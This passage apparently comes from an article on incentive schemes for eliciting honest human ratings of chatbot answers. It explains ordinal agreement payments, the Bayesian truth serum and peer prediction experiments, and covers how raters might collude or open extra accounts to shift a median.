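2. If the first rater picks A, they gain a point if the second picked C over B and lose a point if the second picked B.
3. They also gain a point if the third picked A over C and lose a point if the third picked C.
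4. If the first rater picks B, all these gains and losses are reversed.

A rater who prefers A to B has some reason to think that others will also find A good and B bad. Suppose the rater expects 60% of colleagues to prefer A to C, and 60% to prefer C to B. Picking A then earns 0.4 points on average, while picking B loses 0.4. If everyone clicks on the first answer shown, the gains and losses cancel and nobody earns anything, whereas a simple bonus for agreement would pay everyone in full.

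Raters could still score well by agreeing on an easy rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. They would earn an average of 0.67 points per comparison, because their choices would form a perfectly consistent ranking. Honest raters who shared an underlying ranking but made mistakes on 16% of pairs would earn only 0.31.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay raters for every pair of items that they rank in the same order as another rater. They prove that raters earn the most by ranking honestly, provided that they can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. Raters could, for example, coordinate on the length of the answers or on how cautious each answer sounds.

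The proof also assumes that each rater expects a colleague to agree with them more often than not. This is reasonable when raters are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. But a rater who knows that most colleagues hold the opposite view on abortion would still earn more by hiding their own.

Both groups of researchers tested their payment rules on existing data, including people's rankings of sushi. They calculated what honest and dishonest answers would have earned, but the people who ranked the sushi were not paid under these rules.

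### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a payment rule in 2004 that can reward minority views. In this "Bayesian truth serum", people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The rule pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and raters are also rewarded for accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of raters prefer a frank answer and 60% prefer a cautious one, but the average predictions were 25% and 75%. Choosing the frank answer scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, while choosing the cautious one scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The minority scores higher because its view was more common than raters predicted.

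The method should reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes the frank answer will usually expect more support for it than someone who doesn't, and so will expect it to be more popular than people predict on average. The method needs many people for each question, while a typical pair of chatbot answers gets one or two ratings.

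### What happened when researchers tried it on people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of paying for information that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them. In an early test of peer prediction, Gao and colleagues (2014) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk play a simple reporting game over many rounds. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid better than honest ones. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. But the game made cheating unusually easy, and being honest took no effort, which gave the flat fee an advantage.

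Peer prediction makes honesty the best response when everyone else is honest, but other patterns of behaviour can often sustain themselves too. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes this weakness and proposes a penalty when everyone gives the same answer.

In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers did not explain the formula and just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" because it relies on people trusting that claim, whatever formula the researchers use. The method did reduce dishonesty. Two experiments compared what people said they would give to a good cause with what others gave when real money was at stake.

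| Experiment | Hypothetical question | Same question, told that honesty pays | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013): share of earnings donated | 77% | 47% | 44% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010): share voting to donate | 81% | 66% | 40% |

In Barrage and Lee's experiment, warning people about the bias beforehand worked just as well as promising them that honesty pays. The promise affected only women and participants with little experience of such studies. If the same is true of paid raters, experienced contractors may ignore it. The promise can also be false, because honest answers are sure to earn the most only if everybody else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. Lehmann cites a study in which honest people did not earn the most. A company that made this promise could lose its raters' trust once they compared their earnings.

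A few experiments tested the payments without telling people that honesty would pay. In one by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names and terms they recognised, some of which were made up. They saw their score after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. Baillon and colleagues fully explained a method called peer betting, in which people bet on how others will answer, without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. Self-reported violations of infection safety guidance rose by 10%, which suggests that the payments partly overcame people's wish to look responsible. But participants also said they understood the task less well, and a very similar method had no effect in another study.

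These results are encouraging for cases where people distort their ratings because they want approval. But they come from surveys in which people described themselves or their own choices, and judging two long chatbot answers takes more work.

### When the assumptions fail

The payment methods assume that people care only about the money. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that models of peer prediction and the truth serum leave out any benefit or harm people expect from how their answers are used. A campaigner may give up a few cents to influence what a chatbot says about an election, and a contractor who fears dismissal won't risk a job for a small bonus. Randomized response suits the frightened contractor better, because it hides individual answers.

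The methods for people who do care about the model's behaviour depend instead on the company knowing which qualities of an answer matter to raters. If the company lists length, warmth and caution, but a rater is trying to get the chatbot to recommend a particular brand, the guarantees no longer apply.

Some rules that stop individuals from gaining by lying fail when people lie together. If Ben and Chris each claim that a cautious chatbot is worth $10 to them, caution beats Ana's choice by $20 to $6. Caution would have won without Ben, so he pays nothing, and neither does Chris. They get the chatbot they want for free, although Ana's choice would have won if everyone had reported honestly. The median is harder for groups to manipulate. Hao and Duan note that when the options lie along a single scale, no group can manipulate the median in a way that benefits every member.

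But one person can manipulate the median by opening several accounts. Suppose the rater who wants caution level 10 opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each. The reports are now 3, 5, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 10. An employer usually knows who its contractors are, but a company offering a free chatbot may not know its users' identities, and checking them could make those who fear surveillance less willing to give feedback.

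Paying users for feedback is also hard. Cai and Li argue that contracts and performance tests are not feasible for ordinary, anonymous users. If a company paid for ratings anyway, it would attract people who open accounts to collect the money.

Raters also have to understand that honesty is in their interest. Chatbot users might keep exaggerating even under a rule that made exaggeration useless, like the listeners who tried to influence a music player that ignored them. A company could explain the median in two sentences, but worst-case values across ranges of estimated preferences would be much harder to explain, and most raters would have to take the company's word that honesty was best.

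A company that keeps its current method could at least measure how easy it is to manipulate. It could take one rater's real choices, change them in many ways, retrain a small reward model each time, and record how much the rater could have gained. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a similar test for auctions designed by neural networks. They warn that a weak search for profitable lies can make a rule look safe when a more determined cheat could exploit it.
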